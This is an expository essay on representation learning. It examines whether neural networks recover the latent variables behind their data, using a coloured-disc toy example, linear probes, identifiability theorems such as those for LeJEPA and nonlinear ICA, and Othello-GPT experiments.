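# Representation learning and the claim that models recover the intrinsic structure of data: what the evidence supports

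## What it means for a model to recover the structure of its data

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that deals with how a system turns raw data, such as pixels or text, into an internal code that makes a task easier. Engineers used to design these codes by hand, deciding in advance which edges, word counts or sound frequencies a program should measure. Neural networks learn the code from examples. In *Representation Learning*, an early survey of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wrote that a machine must also learn to "identify and disentangle the underlying explanatory factors" behind its sensory data.

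Later claims go further. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that a network that learns to predict the next word in enough text also learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasts that remark with the opposing view that language models mostly retrieve memorised text approximately. The question is hard to settle partly because "recovering the structure of the data" has several meanings. A toy example is the quickest way to distinguish them.

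### A disc on a screen

Suppose a program draws one coloured disc on a black screen of 64 by 64 pixels. Three numbers determine the picture: the disc's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its colour c, which runs from −1 (pure red) to 1 (pure blue), with the total of red and blue light held constant. These are latent variables, quantities that shape the data but do not appear in them. The program is the data-generating process. For each picture, it outputs a list of 12,288 numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel.

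A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. This produces a new list of numbers, a vector of activations, which is the network's representation of the picture at that layer. Suppose one late layer of the disc network has only three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃.

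The weights start out random. Training changes them in small steps that lower an objective, a number that measures how bad the output is. The objective largely determines which differences between pictures affect z.

In supervised training, people label each picture and the objective penalises the network for predicting the wrong label. If the label is the disc's colour, nothing rewards the network for keeping track of position. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what happens to the unrewarded properties. They generated 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard image networks on samples of them to name one of the three properties. They then measured how well a simple classifier could read each property from the upper layers. The property that determined the label became easier to read than before training,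 unless accuracy was already at its ceiling. The others became harder to read, though they stayed above chance. When shape and colour both determined the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. In some layers of one network, shape was less readable than before training.

Predictive training needs no labels, because the network learns to produce one part of the data from another, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a film, or to reconstruct a whole picture from a compressed code. If the disc drifts one pixel to the right per frame, a network must use both its position and its colour to draw the next frame, so training favours keeping all three latent variables.

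Contrastive training pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same picture and pushes apart the vectors of different pictures. The quality of the resulting representation depends heavily on which alterations are used. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the widely used method SimCLR, no single kind of alteration produced good representations, even though the network could match the pairs almost perfectly. The combination of random cropping and random colour distortion stood out. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that the stronger the colour distortion, the less information about colour the representation retained. This combination would be an odd choice for the disc, because colour distortion rewards the network for ignoring c, and cropping, which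 shifts the disc within the frame, rewards it for ignoring x and y.

### The manifold hypothesis

Almost every list of 12,288 numbers looks like static. The disc pictures fill a tiny part of that space, and because three numbers fix each picture, they form a three-dimensional surface inside it. The manifold hypothesis generalises from cases like this one. It holds that real high-dimensional data, such as photographs or recordings, lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. (A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does.)

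The manifold hypothesis is an assumption about data, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a network. Bengio and colleagues list it among their "priors", general guesses about the world that a learning method can exploit. The data may not have the tidy geometry that the word "manifold" suggests. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025), the low-dimensional set may not be smooth, or may have different dimensions in different places. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence from Brown and colleagues that common image collections fit a union of separate surfaces, roughly one per class of object, better than a single surface.

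Intrinsic dimension is hard to measure even for a simple data set, and the estimate depends partly on the method. One standard collection has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, and researchers generally believe that three quantities generate it, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to this collection. Five gave estimates between about 3.5 and 4.7, and the highest estimate was 25.7.

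*Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, by Donoho and Grimes, studies images of a black disc moving on a white background, a case whose geometry is simple enough for proofs. The question is whether the images alone are enough to recover the disc's positions. Pixel-by-pixel distance does not recover them, because it grows only while two discs overlap. Once they no longer overlap, it stays the same however far apart they are. Isomap, the method the paper analyses, instead measures distance along the surface the images form, using short steps between neighbouring images.

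Because the disc has sharp edges, shifting it by 1/n changes the picture by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The total length of n such steps is then proportional to √n, which grows without limit as the steps shrink. Donoho and Grimes solved this by blurring the disc, measuring every path against a fixed reference path, and then letting the blur go to zero. Distance along the surface then matches distance on the screen, and an idealised Isomap recovers the position of every disc.

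Isomap recovers the positions only up to a rigid motion and a change of scale, so the map doesn't show which way is up. Its assumptions fail when the pictures contain several discs that must not touch, because the impossible arrangements leave gaps in the set of possible ones. When one object can hide another, the distances are wrong even between neighbouring pictures.

### Copied, rotated and twisted codes

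In the example of the coloured disc and its three-number representation, suppose x, y and c vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. We can compare three codes that a network might have learned.

- The copied code is z = (x, y, c).
- The rotated code turns the position axes by 45 degrees: z₁ = (x + y)/√2, z₂ = (y − x)/√2, z₃ = c.
- The twisted code turns the position axes by an angle that depends on the colour: z₁ = x cos πc − y sin πc, z₂ = x sin πc + y cos πc, z₃ = c.

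All three codes contain the same information. The formula x = z₁ cos πz₃ + z₂ sin πz₃ recovers the horizontal position exactly from the twisted code.

The usual instrument for examining a representation is a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a known property from the activations. To probe for x, a researcher takes pictures whose x is on record and fits the weights and the constant in x̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + b so as to minimise the squared error. Pictures that played no part in the fitting then supply the score. That score is usually R², the share of the property's variance that the prediction explains:

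R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and on held-out pictures a bad probe can do worse than that and go negative. For the three codes the values follow from the formulas:

| Code | R² for x from the best single number | R² for x from a linear probe | R² for c from a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
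| Copied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Twisted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probe recovers x exactly from the rotated code, since x = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. On the twisted code its R² is 0. As the colour runs from red to blue, the position axes make a full turn, so each direction cancels against its opposite and no fixed weighting of the three numbers tracks x. Gentler twists give intermediate scores, with an R² of about 0.41 for half the angle and about 0.81 for a quarter of it. So an R² of 0.81 might come from a representation that has lost a fifth of the variation in x, or from one that has kept all of it in a twisted form.

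The linear probe also fails in the other direction, because it can give a perfect score to a code that mixes position with colour. Rotating x together with c, instead of with y, mixes them in two of the three numbers but leaves every probe score at 1. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define a well-separated code using almost the same example, an object that moves around a grid and changes colour. Moving the object should change one part of the vector, and recolouring it should change another. This definition allows any rotation of the position axes among themselves, but it rules out both the twisted code and the rotation of x with c. Higgins and colleagues concede that the mathematics alone does not single out position and colour as the right parts. They assume that the world has a "natural" division and leave the problem of finding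 it to later work.

A network that redraws the picture from z can get a perfect score with any of the three codes, provided that its later layers can undo the twist, so the score can't be used to choose between them. Ruling out the twisted code takes further assumptions, and identifiability theorems state which ones are enough.

A more flexible probe would read x from the twisted code, but a flexible enough probe can itself do the computation that we want to credit to the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the dispute over how flexible a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which a probe can fit only by memorising, and found that nonlinear probes fitted them much better than linear ones. Pimentel and colleagues argued, by contrast, that anyone who wants to estimate how much information a representation holds should use the most powerful probe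 available.

Linear probes can also make a network look better than it is. For this disc, multiplying each pixel's red plus blue brightness by its horizontal position, adding up the products and dividing by the disc's area gives x, to within the coarseness of the pixels. Total blue minus total red, divided by the area, gives c. Both are weighted sums of raw pixels, so a linear probe on the input gets an R² close to 1 before any learning, and a network with the twisted code would have made position harder to read than it was in the input. Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that colour was perfectly readable from a late layer of their untrained networks. A probe score therefore means little without the same probe's scores on the input and on an untrained network for comparison.

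### Four claims, and the tests that bear on them

The claim that a model has recovered the structure of its data can mean any of four things. The weakest is that the model captures regularities of the sample. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source can establish this, but nothing stronger. Mitchell describes a network for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because malignant lesions in the training set were more often photographed with one. This was a real regularity in the collection of photographs, not in skin. Structure that comes from the sample, the objective or the method of analysis is an artefact. In the disc world, a collector who gathered red discs only from the left half of the screen would produce an artefact, and held-out pictures from the same collector would not expose it.

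A stronger claim is that the representation recovers the latent variables. Researchers need the variables' true values to test this, so much of the evidence comes from simulated worlds. The useful experiments combine probes with the baselines above and include combinations that the training data lacked, such as blue discs on the left. Researchers must also specify where the claim applies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that "this property is linearly represented" can be tested only once the researcher names the model, layer, exact property and data set, since the answer can change with any of them.

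Even a perfect probe score does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. If the disc network's next layer multiplied z₃ by zero, a probe could still recover colour with an R² of 1, but colour would have no effect on the network's output. Real networks can also contain information they don't use. Belinkov describes work in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, and probes could still detect the property even though it could not help with the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes only as a source of hypotheses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that the years 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but warn that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

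To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change or delete that variable in the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Results have been mixed. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's representations and found that a high probe score did not reliably predict a large loss of performance. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation followed the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

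The strongest claim is that the model captures what would happen under intervention in the world. In the earlier collection, where discs are red on the left and blue on the right, somebody may have sorted the discs by colour, or the discs may be white and lit by a red lamp from the left and a blue lamp from the right. Both set-ups can produce exactly the same pictures. A model could fit those pictures perfectly, hold x, y and c in a copied code and use all three, and still have no basis for predicting what happens when a hand pushes a red-looking disc to the right. The disc stays red if the collection was sorted, but turns blue if the colour comes from the lamps. More pictures of the same kind will not distinguish the two set-ups, so somebody has to move a disc, or the model needs other grounds for telling them apart. The claim can be tested by comparing the model's prediction with what happens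 when a disc is moved.

### Two definitions of a world model

Much of the debate uses the term "world model". The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that "no one can agree on the details", and published definitions correspond to different ones of the four claims.

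In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) strictly distinguish the world, the data and the network. They say a network contains a world model if there is "some intrinsically simple (e.g., linear) function" from its internal state to a simplified state of the world. For example, such a function could map a robot vacuum cleaner's activations to its position on a floor plan. This definition is close to the claim about latent variables. They also set separate conditions for whether the network learned the model and whether it uses it, but they leave the effects of actions to future work.

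In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, the definition of a world model includes actions. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as "a tuple (S, A, T, ρ₀)", where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, T is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and action, and ρ₀ is a distribution over starting states. An agent can plan with such a model by running T forward before it acts.

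The two definitions classify some simple cases differently. A network that reports the position and colour of a still disc can satisfy Li and colleagues' basic definition, but it has no T and cannot simulate pushing the disc. An ordinary language model automatically satisfies the tuple definition, as *From Tokens to States* points out, because its states can be strings of text, an action can be the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and T can append that token. The world in that model is the text, so satisfying the definition doesn't show whether the network also represents anything the text describes.

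## What can be proved about recovering hidden variables

The copied, rotated and twisted codes can all get a perfect score, so a proof that training recovers the latent variables has to show that every code with the best possible score matches those variables, apart from some stated simple change such as a rotation. This property is called identifiability, and it depends on both the data-generating process and the training objective. The theorems usually assume unlimited data and a learner that reaches the true optimum.

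### Why the pictures alone are not enough

The oldest results come from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to split mixed signals into statistically independent sources, such as recordings from several microphones into separate voices. The mixing is linear if each recording is a weighted sum of the voices. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that linearly mixed sources are identifiable if they do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Gaussian sources leave a rotation undetermined, because a cloud of independent Gaussian points with equal spread looks the same from every angle.

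Hidden variables are much harder to recover when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that infinitely many solutions always exist if nothing limits the mixing functions, and showed how to construct families of them. The standard reference for this result is their 1999 journal paper. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, explain that for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. One such function is the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁, scaled to run from 0 to 1, because this rank is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁. An analyst who requires only that the components be independent could therefore choose any measured variable as one of them.

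A two-dimensional example shows why the data don't help recover the latent variables. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at a point then depends only on its distance r from the centre. Rotating each point around the centre by an angle of πr moves (0.5, 0) a quarter turn to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) a half turn to (−1, 0), and (2, 0) a full turn back to where it started. Points at the same distance from the centre all rotate by the same angle and stay at that distance, so the distribution is unchanged. But the new coordinates mix the old ones in a spiral pattern, and a linear probe for z₁ would get an R² of only about 0.01 from them.

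One program could draw pictures from two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, while another could take scrambled versions of those variables, unscramble them, and then draw the pictures in the same way. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no method that works from the pictures alone can determine which program made them, however many pictures it has.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many other codes that have the same distribution as those variables, but in which every number depends on all of them. The result also applies to the uniformly distributed position of our disc, because we can transform each coordinate to follow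 a bell curve, rotate the pair, and transform the result back to a uniform distribution on the square.

Locatello and colleagues concluded that recovering hidden variables requires a learner with an inductive bias that selects one solution, and data for which that solution is correct. They note that real data may well have this kind of structure. They also trained more than 12,000 models using six existing methods on seven data sets with known latent variables. Random seeds and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without using the true latent variables.

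### What restores identifiability

Later theorems add information that would expose a scrambled code. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, list many such results, most of which use one of these sources:

- Time: in a film, each true latent variable has its own history, whereas the numbers in a scrambled code help to predict one another.
- Auxiliary variables: if every picture comes with a class label or a similar record, the latent variables have to be independent within each class, which is a much stricter demand than independence overall.
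- Paired views: two neighbouring frames, or two versions of one picture, differ by a small change in the latent variables, and scrambling makes that change larger.
- Interventions: when somebody changes one latent variable, the numbers that respond show which part of the code belongs to it.

Other theorems restrict how the images are generated. For example, Donoho and Grimes's result about the moving disc depends on distances along the surface formed by the images matching distances on the screen.

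### A theorem for Gaussian worlds

Klindt and colleagues use paired views in their study of LeJEPA, a training method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It is one of the joint-embedding predictive architectures, which compare or predict representations instead of reproducing pixels.

The proof begins with three assumptions about the world. The latent variables are independent of each other, and so are their changes. The world is stationary, meaning that the second view has the same distribution as the first. The noise is additive: a latent variable's new value is some function of its old value plus a random amount that does not depend on the old value. The main theorem narrows this to a Gaussian world, where every latent variable is a standard Gaussian and changes according to

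z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z′ is the value in the second view, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The variance of z′ is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as stationarity requires. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns the latent variables into pictures, and the network turns each picture into as many numbers as there are latent variables. We write h(z) for the network's output on the picture produced from z.

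The training objective has two parts. Alignment makes the outputs for the two views similar by minimising the average of |h(z′) − h(z)|². A network that gives the same output for every picture would also minimise this, so the second part requires the outputs across all pictures to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. LeJEPA enforces this approximately with a penalty called SIGReg, which compares random one-dimensional projections of the outputs with a bell curve. The spiral scramble satisfies the Gaussian requirement exactly, so only alignment can rule it out.

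With N outputs of variance 1, the alignment loss equals 2N minus twice the sum of each output's correlation with itself across the two views. The task is then to find the functions of z that correlate most strongly across views. For this, Klindt and colleagues use the Hermite polynomials, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. They are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian, and sums of them can represent any function of z with finite variance. For the quadratic one, averaging over the noise gives

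E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

So its correlation across views is ρ². A polynomial of degree d has correlation ρᵈ, and polynomials of different degrees do not correlate across views at all. If a share w₁ of an output's variance is linear, a share w₂ quadratic and so on, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and ρ is below 1, so the sum reaches its maximum of ρ only when the output is entirely linear.

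If ρ = 0.9, an output whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 and an alignment loss of 0.236. A linear output has a correlation of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2. The spiral's correlation is at most about 0.73, because only about 1% of its variance is linear and the rest has degree three or higher.

The theorem follows by adding up the outputs. The loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and a network reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The proof does not require h to be continuous. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with the program Lean, taking some standard lemmas as axioms.

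One motivation for the work is the danger of "scrambling an object's position with its color". The theorem excludes nonlinear scrambles such as the twisted code, but it still allows Q to rotate position together with colour. The definition of Higgins and colleagues rules out such a rotation.

### Only Gaussian latent variables, and only at similar speeds

The converse theorem concerns all worlds that satisfy the three assumptions. If every optimal network with uncorrelated outputs of variance 1 is linear in the latent variables, those variables must be Gaussian. The argument treats each latent variable as wandering continuously under noise of constant strength K. The best output is then the feature φ that changes most slowly, and it satisfies

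(1/p)(K p φ′)′ = −λφ

where p is the density of the latent variable, λ is the rate at which φ loses correlation with its past, and the dashes mark derivatives with respect to z. Linear recovery requires φ(z) = z to be a solution, if we measure z from its mean. Then φ′ = 1 and the equation reduces to K(log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives log p = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, which is the formula for a bell curve.

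For other distributions, the slowest feature still increases with the latent variable, but it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. This distortion rules out exact recovery, but it can be small. Suppose the disc wanders at a constant rate between walls at −1 and 1 and spends equal time everywhere. (The proof lets z range over the whole line, but the same kind of equation applies with walls.) The slowest feature is then sin(πx/2), which compresses the positions near the walls. A linear probe would still recover x from it with an R² of about 0.986.

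The result also concerns a particular learner. Klindt and colleagues give another proof for smooth networks and very small changes between views. It holds for any latent distribution, provided the network's outputs are required to have that same distribution, so a researcher would have to know the distribution beforehand to use it.

How quickly the latent variables change may matter more in practice. The theorem assumes that they all have the same correlation ρ between views. Suppose instead that the disc's position has a correlation of 0.95 and its colour a correlation of 0.85. A quadratic function of position then has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, which is higher than colour's. A network with three uncorrelated outputs therefore gets the best alignment score by using the third for a quadratic function of position instead of colour. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution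 in experiments. The network avoids it only if the fastest latent variable loses correlation less than twice as fast as the slowest.

Even Gaussian latent variables with equal correlations are not quite enough to guarantee recovery. A transition rule that flips the sign of z whenever z lies between −1 and 1, then adds noise, also keeps the distribution Gaussian, but its slowest features differ from those of a linear rule. Klindt and colleagues therefore call the linear transition rule a modelling choice. It follows from the other assumptions only if the two views are close together in a continuous process.

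### Imperfect training, simulations and a robot arm

No training run reaches the optimum exactly, so a further theorem bounds the error. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds that of a linear network with the same output variance, and let ε measure how far the outputs are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), there is some rotation or reflection Q for which

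E|h(z) − Qz|² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

For the output that was 80% linear, δ is 0.236 − 0.2 = 0.036 and 2ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.18, so D is 0.2, which equals the output's nonlinear share. The bound on the error is 0.24, and the actual error is about 0.21. A small excess loss therefore guarantees a small error, but only in a Gaussian world. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many pictures a network needs to reduce δ.

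Klindt and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with 2 to 4,096 latent variables. They scrambled the variables with an invertible network and gave the learner an architecture that could undo the scramble, so the test was favourable. A linear probe got an R² between 0.72 and 0.79 on the scrambled data, and above 0.999 on LeJEPA's learned representations at every size up to 2,048. At 4,096, R² dropped to 0.66 because training batches of 256 examples were too small to estimate the spread of the outputs in so many dimensions. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised R² to 0.9994.

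VICReg, an objective that requires only that outputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance, did as well as LeJEPA up to 2,048 latent variables. The contrastive objective InfoNCE scored only 0.727 at that size, lower than the probe's score on the scrambled data. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to a distance setting that they kept fixed as the number of dimensions grew.

In experiments that varied the shape of the latent distribution from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform, recovery peaked at the Gaussian for all three objectives. LeJEPA's scores stayed high over a wider range of shapes than VICReg's. With only four outputs for eight latent variables, R² fell to 0.49, which is consistent with the network keeping half of the latent space.

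The robot arm is a harder test, because the data are rendered images. The simulated arm has two joints, a shoulder and a wrist, and their angles determine each picture of 64 by 64 pixels. In one condition, Klindt and colleagues drew the angles from a Gaussian world. Recovery rose with the correlation between views, from an R² of 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. In the other, they took the angles from 10,000 recorded episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm toward targets, and paired frames that were between 1 and 64 steps apart:

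| Steps between the paired frames | R² for the code, predicted from the angles | R² for the shoulder, predicted from the code | R² for the wrist, predicted from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The second column gives the total R², which Klindt and colleagues report never exceeds 0.5. This R² measures how much of the code is a linear function of the joint angles. A probe in the usual direction, from the code to the angles, does considerably better at eight steps, so the network still encoded the arm's position, but in a more distorted form.

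The recorded movements break several assumptions. The wrist spent much of its time near two preferred positions, the joints lost correlation at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a full circle. The experiment can't separate the effects of these violations. The test images also came from the Gaussian condition in both cases, so the networks trained on recorded movements were tested on an unfamiliar mix of poses. Still, both conditions used the same arm and renderer and differed only in how poses were chosen, so whether a network recovers the arm's joint angles depends on how the arm moved during data collection.

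Nobody has a list of the true latent variables for photographs, so Klindt and colleagues probed for nine properties that people had annotated in ImageNet pictures, such as pose, colour and background. LeJEPA averaged an accuracy of 0.677, where guessing gives 0.5. Two other methods with the same architecture and training images averaged 0.589 and 0.628, and an untrained network averaged 0.545. LeJEPA made these properties easier to read than the other methods did, but its accuracy was far below the near-perfect recovery in the simulations, and noisy annotations probably explain only part of the gap.

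### A bias toward simple solutions

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) assumes nothing about the distribution of the latent variables except that every combination can occur. It relies instead on the learner's inductive bias and training tasks. Because computers store everything as bits, the paper treats both data and latent variables as strings of +1s and −1s. Any function of such a string is a weighted sum of products of its entries, and the function's degree is the largest number of entries in any of those products. In an example from the blog post *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, the larger of two bits equals ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂, so it has degree 2.

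A learner with a low-degree bias chooses the solution with the lowest total degree among those that fit the data. The total includes both the representation and the functions that compute answers from it. A simplified disc world shows how this bias could help. In it, a is +1 if the disc is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and b is +1 if the disc is blue and −1 if it is red. The code (a, ab) contains the same information as (a, b). If a and b behave like independent coin flips, so do a and ab, so this is a two-bit version of the spiral problem.

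The two codes make different questions easy to answer. A polynomial of degree 1 in (a, b) gives the disc's colour, but from (a, ab) it takes degree 2, because b = a × ab. Determining whether the disc is either blue on the right or red on the left takes degree 2 from (a, b) and only degree 1 from (a, ab).

Zhang and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. For a single task, a separate representation never lowers the total degree, so the simplest solution maps the data directly to the answer. With many tasks, a shared representation lowers the total degree once the degrees it saves add up to more than d², where d is the number of latent bits. But if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every code that keeps the information has the same average total degree. If simple functions of the true latent variables come up somewhat more often, then in the limit of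 infinitely many tasks the lowest-degree solution recovers each latent bit, up to their order and signs. This is stronger than recovery up to a rotation, which can mix position and colour.

The proof needs some tasks whose answer is one of the latent bits. These tasks can be very rare, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings do not need them. The proof also assumes that the learner minimises degree. Different functions may be simple for a network with different building blocks, and Zhang and colleagues show that such a network can learn the wrong variables. In a small experiment, ordinary networks fitted quadratic and cubic curves within the training range but failed outside it. Replacing half of the networks' standard nonlinear units with units that copy or square their input made them extrapolate much better.

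The theorem also does not define what makes a latent variable the true one. If most tasks in the disc world asked about the combination of side and colour, then by the same reasoning, the learner would recover (a, ab). The learner recovers the variables that make its tasks simple, and concluding that these are the quantities that generated the pictures requires a further assumption.

### Agreeing with each other and matching the source

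*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the latent variables behind the data.

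Networks can agree with each other without recovering the true variables. In the example of the disc that wanders between walls, every optimal network would encode the disc's position x as sin(πx/2), up to sign. Two such networks would agree perfectly, but both would distort the position in the same way. In the example where colour changes too fast, independently trained networks could likewise agree on a code that leaves colour out.

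Statistical identifiability needs only modest assumptions about the model. Nelson and colleagues prove that if training fixes a network's final outputs, it also nearly fixes an inner layer, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, provided that the later layers neither stretch nor squeeze distances much. They also measured how well these inner layers agree in pairs of trained models. Their proof of structural identifiability requires further assumptions, including some about the source. The process that produces the data must also roughly preserve distances, and the latent variables must be independent and non-Gaussian. The network must reconstruct its input perfectly. Linear ICA, applied to the representation, can then remove the remaining rotation.

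The LeJEPA theorem requires Gaussian latent variables, so ICA cannot remove the remaining rotation, because rotating an isotropic Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged. We therefore cannot rely on the theorem for exact linear recovery and then use ICA to separate position from colour.

Nelson and colleagues tested their recipe on four image collections with known latent variables. They added ICA to a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a set of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. This raised the average score for how closely each number tracks a single latent variable from 0.39 to 0.65. The best of the specialised methods they compared scored 0.59. But they used the true latent variables to choose the training settings, so the result does not show how to select a good model without them. They also applied ICA to a large network for microscope images of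 cells, which made genetic changes to the cells easier to detect in experimental batches not used to train the classifier. This is evidence that the transformation is useful, but not that the network recovered the true latent variables, because there is no record of them to compare against.

### Assumptions that observations cannot check

All of these theorems depend on facts about the source that researchers usually cannot inspect. An earlier theorem for contrastive learning requires paired views to differ equally in all latent directions, and Nelson and colleagues note that nobody can validate this condition without access to the true latent variables. Klindt and colleagues' central assumption is that the latent variables are Gaussian, and they concede that whether this is true of real latent variables is "unknowable from observations alone".

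One of several replies is that classical ICA also relies on a distributional assumption, since it assumes non-Gaussian sources. This is only partly reassuring, because if the mixing is linear, an analyst using ICA can check whether the recovered components are Gaussian. LeJEPA's outputs can't be used for the same check, since it forces them toward a Gaussian shape whatever the distribution of the latent variables.

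Another reply is that the Gaussian assumes the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. This makes it a reasonable guess when only the mean and covariance are known, but the real variables need not be Gaussian. The paper also argues that the latent variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small independent influences, which tend toward a bell curve by the central limit theorem. Some probably are, but the wrist angle of the paper's own robot arm was not, because a goal-directed controller kept returning it to the same positions.

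Klindt and colleagues call these "arguments rather than evidence" and add that their approximate theorem does not need them. But that theorem is stated for the Gaussian world, and two essential steps of its proof use Gaussian latent variables, so it allows for imperfect training but not for latent variables with other distributions. Their simulations with other distributions answer the objection more directly, since they show that recovery for LeJEPA declines gradually as the latent variables depart from the Gaussian. Those simulations kept the other assumptions in place, though, and recovery can get much worse when several fail together, as the robot arm shows.

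A researcher can check at least one of the theorem's assumptions from the outputs alone, namely that the network has as many outputs as there are latent variables. In two simulated settings, Klindt and colleagues gave the network more and more outputs and measured how many dimensions the outputs filled evenly. The two numbers rose together until there were as many outputs as latent variables, after which the number of evenly filled dimensions fell behind. They also suggest collecting training data by exploring in something close to a random walk, which keeps the data nearer to the theorem's conditions. An engineer can do this with a robot, but not with an existing collection of photographs or text.

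## Board games and street maps: decoding a known state and editing it

A board game comes with a complete record of its latent variables, which a photograph does not. The list of moves so far determines what stands on every square, so a researcher can score a network's representation square by square. The rules also determine which moves would be legal on an altered board, so the researcher can test whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

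Othello is the most studied case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the one played, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

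### Learning the game from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of previous moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 human championship games.

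The synthetic version's top-rated move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain its performance.

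Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

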